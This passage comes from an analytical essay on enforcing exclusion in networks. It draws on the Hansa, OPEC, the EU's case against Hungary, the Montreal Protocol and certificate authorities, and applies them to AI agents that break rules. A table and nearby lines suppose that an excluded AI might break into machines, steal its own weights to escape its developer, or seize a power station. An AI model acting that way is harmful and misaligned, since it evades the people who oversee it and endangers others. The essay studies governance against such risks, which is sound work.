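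The threat of exclusion had also become less credible. Cologne had ignored the embargoes of 1435 and 1451 and remained a member, and it had seen the Prussian towns do the same in 1388. Its interests had also diverged from those of the other towns. *Nachrichten aus Köln* (Hesse 2012), a study of the city council's letters, treats the exclusion together with two other disputes, over the Hansa's policy towards England and over a levy called the *Schoss*. The levy supported the Bruges kontor, and as early as 1448 Cologne had objected to paying it on trade outside Flanders. Resentment over such payments gives a member less reason to make sacrifices for the network's embargoes.

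The exclusion was temporary. In 1474 a treaty signed at Utrecht ended the war, restored the Hansa's privileges in England and confirmed its ownership of the Steelyard. Cologne's merchants no longer had an advantage over their German rivals in England, and their city was helping to organise resistance to Charles the Bold, the duke of Burgundy, who was besieging the nearby town of Neuss. Both developments probably made staying outside the Hansa less attractive. If so, exclusion began to put pressure on Cologne only after the other towns' success against England had weakened its outside option.

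### Doing business with an excluded agent

Suppose a network excludes a capable AI agent for breaking its rules. The agent is in the ruler's position, and the companies that used to hire it are in the merchants'. Whether they need a coordinated boycott depends on how much income the agent would lose if one of them left. If it earns the same from every customer and could serve many more, each one who leaves costs it money, and separate boycotts may be enough. But if it has only enough computing power for some of the customers who want it, another will replace any who leaves. It can then cheat a few customers without losing income, and only a boycott by nearly everyone will hurt it.

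That boycott would become more tempting to break as it spread, because the agent would have spare capacity and could offer the remaining customers lower prices or faster work. Suppose membership is worth 6 per period more to an operator than being outside, as in the first worked example, and dealing secretly with the excluded agent brings in another 4. If the network finds out, the operator loses its membership but can go on working with the agent, so expulsion leaves it only 2 per period worse off than if it had refused the deal. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and δ at 0.9, the expected loss from expulsion is 9, which exceeds the gain of 4, so the operator turns the deal down. If other customers then leave the agent and the deal becomes worth 8, the operator would be better off outside the network with the agent than inside without it, and even certain detection would not deter it.

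A network could make such deals less attractive by letting an excluded agent return once it compensates its victims. Customers who helped the agent during its exclusion would then have less reason to rely on it, because it may leave them when it is readmitted. They can rely more on a permanently banned agent, which has no better partners to return to. This is another reason, besides the risk of mistakes, to prefer graduated sanctions to permanent expulsion for all but the worst offences.

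Enforcement also depends on whether the excluded agent can replace what the network provides. An operator that gets payment services from the network and only research from the agent is like Cologne in 1358, which had an attractive offer that could not make up for what it would lose elsewhere. If the agent and its remaining partners can also supply payment services, the operator would lose less by accepting the agent's offer, like Cologne in 1471.

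## Will the others enforce exclusion? States and internet certificates

The Hansa expelled too few members to show how often exclusion works. Modern states have left a longer record. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found 488 departures from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* divides these into 387 withdrawals, in which a state chose to leave, and 101 suspensions, in which the other members took away some or all of a state's rights for breaking a rule. The suspensions include a few permanent expulsions.

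### Whom states suspend

Almost 70 per cent of the suspensions followed a coup, serious election irregularities or another retreat from democracy and human rights. Organisations were significantly less likely to suspend a state that had oil, a large economy or an alliance with a regional power, so powerful members often escaped a penalty that weaker ones might have received for the same conduct.

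Some organisations rarely suspend members. *Incidences of Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) counts ten suspensions by the African Union and its predecessor between 1991 and 2014, and none by the European Union. Africa had far more coups in those years, so the difference doesn't prove that the African Union is stricter.

Almost 80 per cent of suspended states eventually return, but organisations sometimes readmit a state that has not fully met their conditions, so not every return is a success. In a draft paper, *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) try to separate the effect of a suspension from that of the coup or fraud that prompted it. They find that suspension worsens a state's political risk scores, lowers investors' confidence and makes sanctions by other organisations more likely, especially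 if the state is economically weak. On its own, however, suspension has no effect on the state's level of democracy or on how soon it holds an election.

This tests a weak form of exclusion. A suspended government usually loses its vote and its seat at meetings but keeps its trade, so v − o in the compliance condition is small. The gain g is very large, because a successful coup gives its leaders control of a country.

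Suspended states can also leave, and they may leave some bodies while staying in others. The Council of Europe, whose human rights court hears complaints against member governments, suspended Russia in February 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia withdrew in March, before the Council could expel it, and its citizens lost the right to bring new cases against it. In May its foreign ministry listed the World Trade Organization among the other bodies it might leave, but Russia did not leave, perhaps because it valued that membership more. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left West Africa's regional bloc after their suspensions and formed their own alliance, an alternative that none of them would have had alone.

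States usually threaten to leave international organizations as a way of bargaining. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that states carry out only about 10 per cent of these threats, and that about half of the states that leave come back. States are more likely to leave when their power is declining, because their bargaining position will only get worse. Rising states have a reason to stay and renegotiate later. If capable AI agents behave like rising states, a network may see few departures while its strongest members are gaining power relative to it.

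Losing a powerful member may also do less damage than the other members fear. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals in general did not cause an organisation to end, though the departure of a founding member could hasten its end. Withdrawals by economically powerful states even seemed to help organisations survive, often because reforms followed or the state returned.

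### Russia and the ozone treaty

Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 can trade with each other in goods they agreed not to trade with outsiders. They agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs used in refrigerators, sprays and foam, and not to trade these chemicals, or certain products containing them, with states outside the treaty. They considered extending the ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, found this impractical, and kept the power to do it later.

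Russia was the hardest case for this system. It was the only producer in its region and the main supplier to at least 20 countries, as Werksman (1996) explains in *Compliance and Transition*. In May 1995 it told the other members that it would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending production and consumption of the main chemicals, and that it wanted up to five more years. Russia could have withdrawn from the treaty after a notice period, but Werksman thinks the trade limits helped keep it in. Outside the treaty, it could have made enough for its own needs but would have lost potentially lucrative customers in developing countries. Its weak economy also left it dependent on the goodwill of the rich countries that supported the treaty.

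The members refused to formally extend the deadline. In December 1995, UNEP's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to export the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it ensured nobody resold them to other treaty members. The text only implied a ban on other exports, but Russia began to restrict them. The decision also recommended foreign aid, which would stop if Russia left questions from the treaty's compliance committee unanswered.

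Developing countries that competed with Russia for customers had pressed for tighter limits. They stood to gain trade if Russia lost it, unlike merchants who gave up trade by joining an embargo against Bruges. An exclusion needs little internal enforcement when members gain from it in this way.

Russia objected to the decision and demanded a vote. The treaty's secretariat replied that, by established practice, one member's objection did not prevent consensus. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one". It stops a lone offender from vetoing a decision, but it would not have stopped two offenders from protecting each other. A second objection was quite possible, since Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine had joined Russia in warning that they might miss their own obligations.

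The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, planned to pay for three sets of Russian projects in instalments and attached conditions to each set. The first grant was US$8.6 million. Oberthür, in *Study of Impacts of GEF Activities on Phase-Out of Ozone Depleting Substances*, notes that the fund made its support for Russia and its neighbours depend on approval by the compliance committee, so the committee could both judge a country's conduct and hold up its aid.

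Russia's CFC consumption, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. Under UNEP's *Decision X/26* in 1998, the members would treat Russia as a member in good standing, with continued aid, as long as it met a new timetable. If it did not, they would consider trade measures to cut off the supply of the chemicals. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reports that ten donor countries had by then offered US$19 million to close Russian factories that held almost half of the world's CFC production capacity.

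Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, according to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*, but it stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000, almost five years after the original deadline. The members responded to the missed targets by recommending more aid. After inspectors confirmed the closures, the World Bank paid seven Russian companies US$17.3 million and planned to monitor their plants for another five years (edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*).

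The treaty did not cause most of the decline. World Bank figures show Russian production falling from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, and Russia attributed the early part of that fall to economic collapse. The members had to eliminate roughly the last tenth, which cost the donors about US$1,400 per tonne of 1998 output. The trade threat gave Russia a reason to keep negotiating, and payment on proof of closure made compliance affordable. This case does not show whether the threat would have worked without the money, because the members never tried it alone.

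### A violation that ended without a vote

The treaty faced another test after the worldwide ban on CFC production took effect in 2010. From 2013, emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, rose when they should have been falling. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, and later work traced about half of it to illegal production in eastern China. The Chinese government then cracked down, as Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise of a Climate Super-Pollutant* recounts.

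Global CFC-11 emissions fell from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, Science News reported. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that the region emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017. Because of the violation, old foam and equipment there may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and will release it gradually.

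The other members never had to decide whether to exclude China, which would have been far harder than restricting Russia's exports. The violators were companies within China's jurisdiction, and its government could close them down. Advocates of registration want something similar from an operator. This worked because the Chinese government chose to act once the evidence was public, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if the government itself wanted the violation.

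### Why the European Union withheld money from Hungary

The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of its treaty, but it has never done so. In September 2018 the European Parliament voted by 448 to 197 to start proceedings against Hungary over threats to judicial independence, press freedom and other values. A formal warning would require four-fifths of the member governments to support it. Suspending Hungary's vote would require every other national leader to agree that Hungary was seriously and persistently breaching the Union's values.

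The governments never reached that vote because Hungary had an ally to protect it. Poland had also faced proceedings since 2017, and the two governments promised to block sanctions against each other. After Poland changed government in late 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would protect Hungary. If a rule bars only the accused from voting, two offenders who trust each other can protect each other completely.

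Withholding money was easier. Under a regulation adopted in 2020, governments can suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law put the Union's budget at risk. This takes a qualified majority (55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population), so Hungary and Poland could not block it together. They tried to stop the regulation by holding up the Union's budget, and obtained a delay while the Union's highest court reviewed the rules.

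In December 2022 the governments froze €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. The European Commission, the Union's executive, separately refused to reimburse spending from other development funds until Hungary met conditions on its courts and civil rights. Together, the two measures affected about €22 billion. A further €5.8 billion in pandemic recovery grants depended on 27 reforms. The total was more than a tenth of Hungary's annual output, though the payments would have been spread over several years. The other countries gave up nothing by withholding the money, whereas a trade embargo would have hurt their own exporters.

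In May 2023 Hungary changed its laws to give an independent council of judges more power over the courts, and that December the Commission released about €10.2 billion. The release came a day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to block decisions on Ukraine. The European Parliament suspected a bargain and sued the Commission, which maintained that Hungary had met the conditions. Whatever the motive, punishment is weaker when the member keeps its vote, because it can demand relief in return for cooperation on something else.

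The remaining pressure did not make Viktor Orbán's government yield. Hungary permanently lost just over €1 billion at the end of 2024 because it had not met the conditions in time, and lost about as much again a year later. In April 2026 voters replaced Orbán's government with one led by Péter Magyar, who had campaigned on recovering the money. Corruption and a stagnant economy also counted against Orbán, so it is hard to say how much the withheld funds contributed to his defeat. Magyar's government had little time, because the recovery scheme required countries to complete their reforms by 31 August 2026 and allows no payments after the end of that year. By late 2026 Hungary had a government that wanted to meet the conditions, but it was unclear how much of the money it could still collect.

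### How browser makers removed Symantec

Browser makers exclude certificate authorities without any vote among states. These authorities are companies that issue the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. Each browser has a list of authorities it accepts, and it warns visitors away from sites whose certificates come from anyone else. When the main browsers drop an authority, websites have almost no reason to buy its certificates.

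Symantec held about 30 per cent of the certificate market in 2017, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017). In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for Google.com that Google had never requested. According to HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017), an investigation followed, after which Google alleged that Symantec had improperly issued more than 30,000 certificates. Symantec admitted to problems with only 127. Google's main complaint was that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates in its name without supervising them properly.

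An immediate ban would have broken a large part of the web. Google (2017) instead announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and told site owners they could get replacements from any other authority Chrome trusted. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) gave the later dates.

| Date | What Chrome stopped accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | New certificates from Symantec's old systems |
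| About 17 April 2018 | Certificates issued before June 2016 |
| About 16 October 2018 | All remaining certificates from the old systems |
| 1 January 2019 | The same certificates in businesses that had used a temporary exemption |

Symantec agreed to sell the business to DigiCert, a competitor, for $950 million and a 30 per cent stake. DigiCert checked the customers again and issued more than 5 million replacement certificates, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *DigiCert works with its customers and partners*. Rowley (2018) of DigiCert reported in *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust of Symantec-Issued TLS Certificates* that by September 2018 only 1 to 2 per cent of the million most popular sites still had to switch. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, still postponed its own final step by one release because of these remaining sites.

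Symantec's size delayed its exclusion but did not prevent it. A handful of companies make the browsers that most people use, and Google could act without persuading thousands of websites to join a boycott. A site owner who ignored the decision would have lost visitors, so enforcement was automatic. Replacement certificates were also cheap and did the same job, so no site owner had a strong reason to fight for Symantec.

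Browser makers used the same method in 2024 against Entrust, a much smaller authority. Entrust had issued more than 26,000 certificates that broke industry rules and failed to revoke them on time. Google judged that Entrust had repeatedly promised improvements without delivering them. In June, Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates Entrust issued after a date that autumn, and Mozilla followed a month later. Existing certificates stayed valid until they expired, so site owners did not need another supplier until their next renewal. Entrust began reselling another authority's certificates, and in 2025 it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor.

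### Who has to agree, and who pays

| Case | Who had to agree | Cost to the enforcers | Could others replace the member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's ozone-depleting exports | All members but one | Low, though donors paid to close factories | Yes, rival producers wanted its customers |
| Hungary's voting rights | Every other government | High for a government that needed Hungary's protection | No, a state's vote has no substitute |
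| Hungary's EU money | The Commission, or a qualified majority | Almost none | No replacement needed |
| Symantec's certificates | Each browser maker separately | High if sudden, low if gradual | Yes, any trusted authority |

Voting rules mattered most when a member had allies. The unanimity rule let one friendly government shield Hungary, much as the consensus rule has let the United States keep the World Trade Organization's appeals court empty. But even a good voting rule would not have made browser makers want to ban Symantec suddenly, because they would all have faced angry users. A long timetable and available substitutes solved that problem.

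The same considerations apply to a large AI provider whose agents many firms rely on. Suppose a network has 1,000 member firms, 300 of which use the provider's agents, and the provider's violations cost every member firm 0.5 per period. With δ at 0.9, ending the violations from the next period onward is worth 4.5 to each firm today, or 4,500 in all. Suppose also that switching to another provider would cost each of the 300 firms 6 over the coming period, or 1,800 in all. The network as a whole would then gain from excluding the provider.

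However, each of the 300 firms would lose 1.5. If every firm votes for its own interest, 70 per cent support exclusion, which is enough under a two-thirds rule but not under a four-fifths rule like the one for a formal warning to Hungary. If the provider served 600 firms, exclusion would fail even under a simple-majority rule, although it would still be worth its cost of 3,600.

The network could change the result by paying the firms that have to switch. With 300 such firms, compensation of a little over 1.5 each would cost about 450, a small part of the 3,150 that the other 700 expect to gain. The ozone treaty's donors similarly paid Russian producers to close. A sudden ban would be much harder to justify. If switching overnight cost each firm 40, the total would be 12,000, while ending the violations one period earlier would save 5,000.

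A single gatekeeper could avoid the vote, as Google did, but only if the provider's customers could not easily switch to another gatekeeper. Websites could not move their visitors out of Chrome, but agents that JPMorgan blocked could pay with another bank's card. A payment network that expelled a popular AI provider might lose the provider's customers to a rival network, so it would have reason to hesitate unless its rivals expelled the provider too.

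Replacing an AI provider may also be harder than replacing a certificate authority. DigiCert could issue millions of certificates at little cost, but an AI company needs computing power for every customer it takes on. If competitors are already using all of their computing power, the excluded provider's customers can't switch to them, however much time they are given. Selling the business to a better-run company, as Symantec did, would help if careless management had caused the violations, but not if the fault lay in the model itself, because the buyer would acquire the same model. A network that wants to be able to exclude its largest provider would have to prepare in advance by making sure that its members can switch models and that other providers keep some capacity free.

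## Does the powerful member still need the others?

A network that could replace its largest member may still have no leverage over it, because the member may be able to replace the network. Irrigation canals show how membership can lose its advantage over the outside option. Upstream farmers have every physical advantage over downstream farmers, but they sometimes share the water anyway.

### What successful commons have in common

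In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed eight design principles that seemed to characterise communities with a long record of managing shared forests, fisheries, pastures or canals. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 77 cases drawn from 91 later studies. The review recorded, where the evidence allowed, whether each community had succeeded and which principles it met. It split three of the eight principles into two parts each.

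| Condition | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules of use that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Somebody monitors use | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
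| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government lets users organise themselves | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Small organisations sit within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Successful communities met each condition more often than failed ones, though the difference in the last row could be due to chance. The counts do not prove that the principles caused the success. Each row covers only the cases whose authors discussed that condition, and Cox and colleagues followed those authors' judgements even where their own impressions differed. Graduated sanctions are a fairly weak predictor, since more than a third of the failed communities had them too.

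None of the eight principles requires strong members to need weak ones. The principle that benefits should match contributions comes closest, and it has one of the best records in the table. But it protects a weak member only while the others want what that member contributes.

### Head-enders and tail-enders

Farmers near the source of a canal, the head-enders, can water their fields first. Tail-enders, at the far end, get whatever water the head-enders let past. In many Nepalese irrigation systems, the headworks (the structure that diverts the river into the canal) is a dam of mud and wood that the farmers have to repair or rebuild repeatedly. Head-enders seldom have enough labour to do this alone. Ostrom explains in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that they need the tail-enders, who can therefore bargain for water at the annual meeting that assigns the work.

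Ostrom and her colleagues compared 183 Nepalese irrigation systems run by farmers with 48 run by a government agency. Adequate water reached the tail end predictably in 53 per cent of the farmers' systems and 11 per cent of the agency's, even though most of the agency's systems had steel gates and cement-lined canals. The farmers' systems still did better after the researchers allowed for size and slope. Ostrom attributes this to permanent headworks, which save so much labour that farmers at the head of the canal no longer need help, so they soak their own fields before letting any water through.

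*Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner, 1993) analyses how the two groups decide whether to contribute to upkeep, and how a bargain between them can benefit both. An example with invented numbers shows how a better dam can destroy that bargain. A well-repaired mud dam delivers ten units of water, but the head-enders can only repair it enough to deliver five if they work alone. Each of the first five units a group receives adds 10 to its harvest, and each further unit adds 2. Alone, the head-enders harvest 50. If they give the tail-enders four units in return for help, they keep six and harvest 52, while the tail-enders harvest 40.

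Then a donor pays for a concrete dam that delivers ten units with hardly any upkeep. The head-enders take all ten and harvest 60, and the tail-enders harvest nothing. The total harvest falls from 92 to 60, though the dam works perfectly. Ostrom (1993) used this kind of analysis in *Constituting Social Capital and Collective Action* to explain why many donor-funded irrigation works had done more harm than good.

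In principle, the tail-enders could buy water instead of working for it. The four units they lost are worth 8 to the head-enders and 40 to them, so any price between 8 and 40 would benefit both groups. But Ostrom notes that the agency's systems did not collect fees consistently or spend them on the canal whose users had paid them. The head-enders therefore no longer needed the tail-enders' labor and had not come to depend on their fees.

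A 1998 book by Lam Wai Fung tested the argument statistically. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002), in *Unequal Irrigators*, report that his main data covered 127 Nepalese irrigation systems, and that those with modern headworks were in worse physical condition and delivered water less well, and the farmers on them grew less. Lam attributed this to a shift in bargaining power towards the farmers at the head of the canal. Aubriot (2002), in *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, a review of Lam's book, accepts that the result is important but doubts the method, because many of the variables were rough grades such as low, moderate and high, and the book gives little detail about how the farmers' organisations worked or their histories.

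Governments and donors often built permanent headworks without first establishing who already had rights to the water, and that alone could have caused the trouble. However, systems with fully lined canals did well. Lining is also modern engineering, but it carries more water to the tail end without reducing the need for the tail-enders' labour at the headworks. Aubriot also cites earlier research in the Nepalese hills, which found that farmers were better organised where the main canal was long and needed a lot of maintenance. Both findings fit the bargaining explanation better than the idea that modern engineering is harmful in general.

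Outside earnings have a similar effect. In a survey of 48 irrigation units in south India, villages with better bus or telephone links to towns maintained their canals less well, broke more rules and had more disputes over water. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson also report that in Mali and Mauritania, the owners of large herds, many of them absentees, cared much less than small herders about local arrangements to prevent overgrazing.

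Wealth alone does not make a member unreliable. A landowner whose fields take most of the water may clean the canal even if nobody else helps, because he gets so much of the benefit. Unlike the absentee herd owner, who can move his animals elsewhere, he can't move his fields.

### How the Hansa's towns stopped needing each other

In 1358, a German merchant had no good substitute for the Hansa. By the mid-1400s, Dutch merchants were offering one. According to Works in Progress, they refined their own salt from seawater over cheap peat fires and built ships large enough to gut and salt the catch at sea. Their fish was worse than the Scandinavian fish Hanseatic merchants sold, but it cost less. They also sold cheaper cloth, charged less for freight, and sailed upriver to buy directly from inland producers, bypassing merchants in the Hanseatic ports.

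This hurt Lübeck and helped Danzig, another leading member. Danzig lived by exporting grain, and the Dutch had ships to carry it and customers to buy it. By 1475 almost a third of the ships that docked at Danzig were Dutch. When the Hansa went to war with the Dutch in 1438 and restricted their passage into the Baltic, the Teutonic Order took the Dutch side and impounded the goods of Lübeck's merchants. Expelling Danzig would probably have pushed even more of its grain trade towards the Dutch. Breslau, an inland town in Silesia, left in 1474. Works in Progress cites it as a town that withdrew once the duties of membership outweighed the benefits.

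The Hansa's admission rules made matters worse. It reserved its privileges for merchants from northern Germany and worked hard to keep foreigners from sharing them, so it could not admit the Dutch as they grew. The Dutch were the most capable outsiders, and they gave every member an alternative to the Hansa.

Cities were also starting to provide the kontors' services themselves. Antwerp published a code of commercial customs in 1545 after consulting foreign merchants, who then had less need of an association to settle their disputes or negotiate their legal rights. The decline also had outside causes, as the channel linking Bruges to the sea silted up and Ivan III of Russia closed the Novgorod kontor in 1494. These events also left the remaining members with less to lose by acting independently.

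### Why the United Arab Emirates left OPEC

OPEC, an organisation of oil-exporting countries, gives its members production quotas to support the price of oil. Countries outside the group sell their oil at the same high price without a quota, so the price is not a club good and expulsion is almost no threat. A member stays because it fears that leaving would bring the price down, or because it values the political ties.

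The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC on 1 May 2026, after 59 years as a member. Its quota had become very expensive. Neil Atkinson, who used to work at the International Energy Agency (IEA), recalls that in 2019 the IEA already estimated that the UAE was producing well above its quota, which the UAE denied. *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) describes how the state oil company, ADNOC, later raised capacity to around 4.3 million barrels a day, with plans for 5 million by the end of the decade. In 2021, a quarrel between the UAE and Saudi Arabia forced OPEC+ to adjourn a meeting. In 2024, OPEC raised the UAE's quota by 300,000 barrels a day to try to keep it content.

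That was not enough, because the quota that would have applied in May 2026, about 3.45 million barrels a day, would have left a fifth of the UAE's capacity idle. If we ignore the cost of pumping, the UAE earns more by leaving unless its departure lowers the price by more than 20 per cent. With the same quota and a capacity of 5 million barrels a day, the price would have to fall by more than 31 per cent before leaving reduced its earnings. As ADNOC added capacity, membership became less attractive to the UAE, although OPEC's rules had not changed.

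Politics also mattered. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had taken different sides over Sudan and Yemen, and they were competing to be the region's financial centre. Atkinson compares ADNOC to Venezuela's state oil company in the 1990s, which also expanded far beyond its quota and saw OPEC as an obstacle. Venezuela stayed in OPEC because Hugo Chávez won the 1998 election and ended the company's ambitions. So spare capacity gives a member a motive to leave, but whether it leaves depends on its government.

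The UAE's oil output has risen since it left OPEC. It produced 3.917 million barrels a day in September, according to OPEC figures compiled from secondary sources and reported by Reuters in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). That is 15 per cent more than in February and 470,000 barrels a day above its old quota.

The UAE's production rose by about 510,000 barrels a day between February and September, but it is hard to say how much of that came from leaving, because the US-Israeli war with Iran began at the end of February and disrupted shipping throughout the Gulf. The old quota would have allowed only about 40,000 barrels a day of the increase, so if the UAE would otherwise have obeyed it, leaving made most of the increase possible. But the UAE may have been willing to exceed the quota anyway, as the IEA believed it had in 2019. The UAE also had to get its oil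 past the Strait of Hormuz, which it did partly by transferring much more of it from one ship to another. Its neighbours in OPEC+, apart from Oman, were pumping less than their quotas allowed.

Analysts disagree along the same lines. Rahul Choudhary of Rystad Energy told Reuters that leaving had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects thought the main reason was that the UAE took risks to restart exports before other producers in the region. Both could be right, since the UAE needed both the freedom to sell more and a way to ship it.

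The figures are in dispute. The IEA expected the UAE to produce 4.4 million barrels of crude a day in September, almost half a million more than OPEC's figure. ADNOC told Reuters the data were wrong, but did not say which numbers it meant or provide others.

OPEC has lost influence in the oil market. Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026) reports this estimate from the US Energy Information Administration. Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd* reports an IEA forecast that UAE output will pass that level in 2027. The remaining members have not yet had to choose between cutting their own production to defend the price and letting it fall. While the war keeps supplies short and prices high, they can leave room for the UAE's extra oil at little cost. They will face that choice once Gulf exports recover.

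### Exclusion as a reason to build a substitute

The UAE spent years preparing to do without OPEC, and Russia also had some years to prepare for losing SWIFT, the Belgium-based network through which banks send each other payment instructions. Western politicians first talked of cutting Russia off in 2014, after it annexed Crimea, and Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS, that year. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March and the largest, Sberbank, in June. The EU left Gazprombank connected at the time because European companies needed it to pay for Russian gas.

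SPFS carried messages between banks inside Russia, but it was a poor replacement for SWIFT abroad because few foreign banks used it. Russia's trade shifted towards China, and the yuan's share of Russian export payments rose from almost nothing before the invasion to about a third in 2023. In December 2023 the United States responded by threatening sanctions on foreign banks that served Russia's war industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments. In 2024 the European Union banned its own banks outside Russia from connecting to SPFS. Both measures were internal enforcement. The American threat worked because Chinese banks still had more to lose from being cut off from the dollar than they could gain from Russian customers.

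Disconnection hurt Russia, but other governments also saw that they might be next. Suppose an operator has the starting values of the first worked example, where membership is worth 10 per period and the outside option 4. For a one-time cost of 10, it could build a payment system that raises its outside option to 7. If the network expelled it, the system would add 3 in every later period, which is worth about 27 today. If the operator puts its chance of expulsion at 10 per cent, it values the system at 2.7, less than the system costs, and does not build it. Then the network expels a competitor on unclear grounds, and the operator raises its estimate to 50 per cent. The system is now worth 13.5, so the operator builds it. This cuts the threat of exclusion from 27 to 13.5, so the operator would now take a gain of 20 that it would have passed up before.

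A network can limit this effect by excluding members only on narrow, predictable grounds. An operator that knows it can stay in by following the rules has much less reason to pay for a substitute.

### What an AI agent gets from a network

Some of what a capable AI agent receives from others would be far easier to replace than the rest.

| Benefit | Who supplies it | How an excluded agent might replace it |
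|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies and other owners of data centres | Rent from a company outside the network, or break into other machines |
| Energy | Power companies, through the data centre | Very hard without control of power plants and grid connections |
| Data | Websites, customers and other agents | Use public copies, its own records or data that models generate |
| Customers | Marketplaces and payment networks | Join a rival marketplace, or sell to other excluded agents |
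| Legal protection | Courts, through the operator | Deal only in instalments or against deposits, or find an operator in another country |

Data and customers are the easiest to replace, so an agent can leave a network of websites or shops more easily than one that includes the cloud companies. Leaving is even harder if the agent's developer keeps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on company machines, because the agent would have to steal them to run anywhere else.

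Computing power and energy depend on people who build data centres, lay cables, replace failed parts and run power stations. These people resemble the tail-enders who turn out each year to mend the dam. Robots that could do this work under an AI's direction would be the equivalent of permanent headworks. The lesson of the Nepalese cases is to settle who has a claim on the output before anyone builds the robots, while the people who could be cut out still have bargaining power.

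### Comparative advantage when labour can be copied

Salib and Goldstein hope that AIs will keep buying human labour even after they surpass people at every task. The usual argument is that, because of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can produce 20 designs or carry out 10 safety reviews in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or carry out 4 reviews. If the AI does four reviews itself, it spends 24 minutes in which it could have produced 8 designs. If it instead gives the person 4 designs in exchange for the reviews, it comes out 4 designs ahead. The person also gains, because an hour of designing would have produced only 1. The AI is better at both tasks, but it still benefits from having someone else do the reviews because it can produce so many designs in that time.

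This assumes that the AI's hours are scarce. If the owner can start another copy, reviews no longer take any time away from design, and they cost only what the extra copy costs to run. Let k be that cost per hour, a the number of reviews a copy completes in an hour and h the number a person completes. No employer would pay the person more per hour than

k × h/a

which is 0.4k in the example. If a person needs $2 for each hour worked to pay for food and shelter, the wage can cover this only while a copy costs at least $5 an hour.

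| Cost of running one more copy for an hour | Highest hourly wage for a person | Covers $2 of subsistence? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $8.00 | Yes |
| $5 | $2.00 | Just |
| $1 | $0.40 | No |

If each design sells for a dollar, an hour of the AI's time earns $20, so the $20 row matches the original example. In the last row, the person still has a comparative advantage in reviewing, and an employer would still gain by hiring them at 30 cents. The theory implies only that some trade is better than none, and the wage may be too low to live on.

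Changes in k will depend largely on chips and energy. If demand for AI work grows faster than the supply of both, the price of an hour of computing will rise and human wages can stay well above subsistence. If supply catches up, k falls towards the bare cost of hardware and electricity. Cheaper AI labour would also make many goods cheaper, so $2 might overstate what a person needs. But data centres may also need the land and energy used for food and housing, so food and housing prices could rise while wages fall.

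The formula would not apply to some work. Customers may insist on a human nurse or priest, and a law can require a person to approve certain decisions. More copies of the AI would not meet either requirement. But a legal requirement creates a need for people only as long as the AI and its owners need the law.

People could also be needed for what they own. Someone whose labour is worth 40 cents an hour may still own shares in a power station or the land under a data centre, and can withhold them from an AI that breaks the rules. They would be like a tail-ender who pays fees instead of working. Being needed for property is riskier than being needed for labour, because a strong enough AI could seize the power station, whereas a worker has to be alive and willing.

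### What open-weight models do for operators

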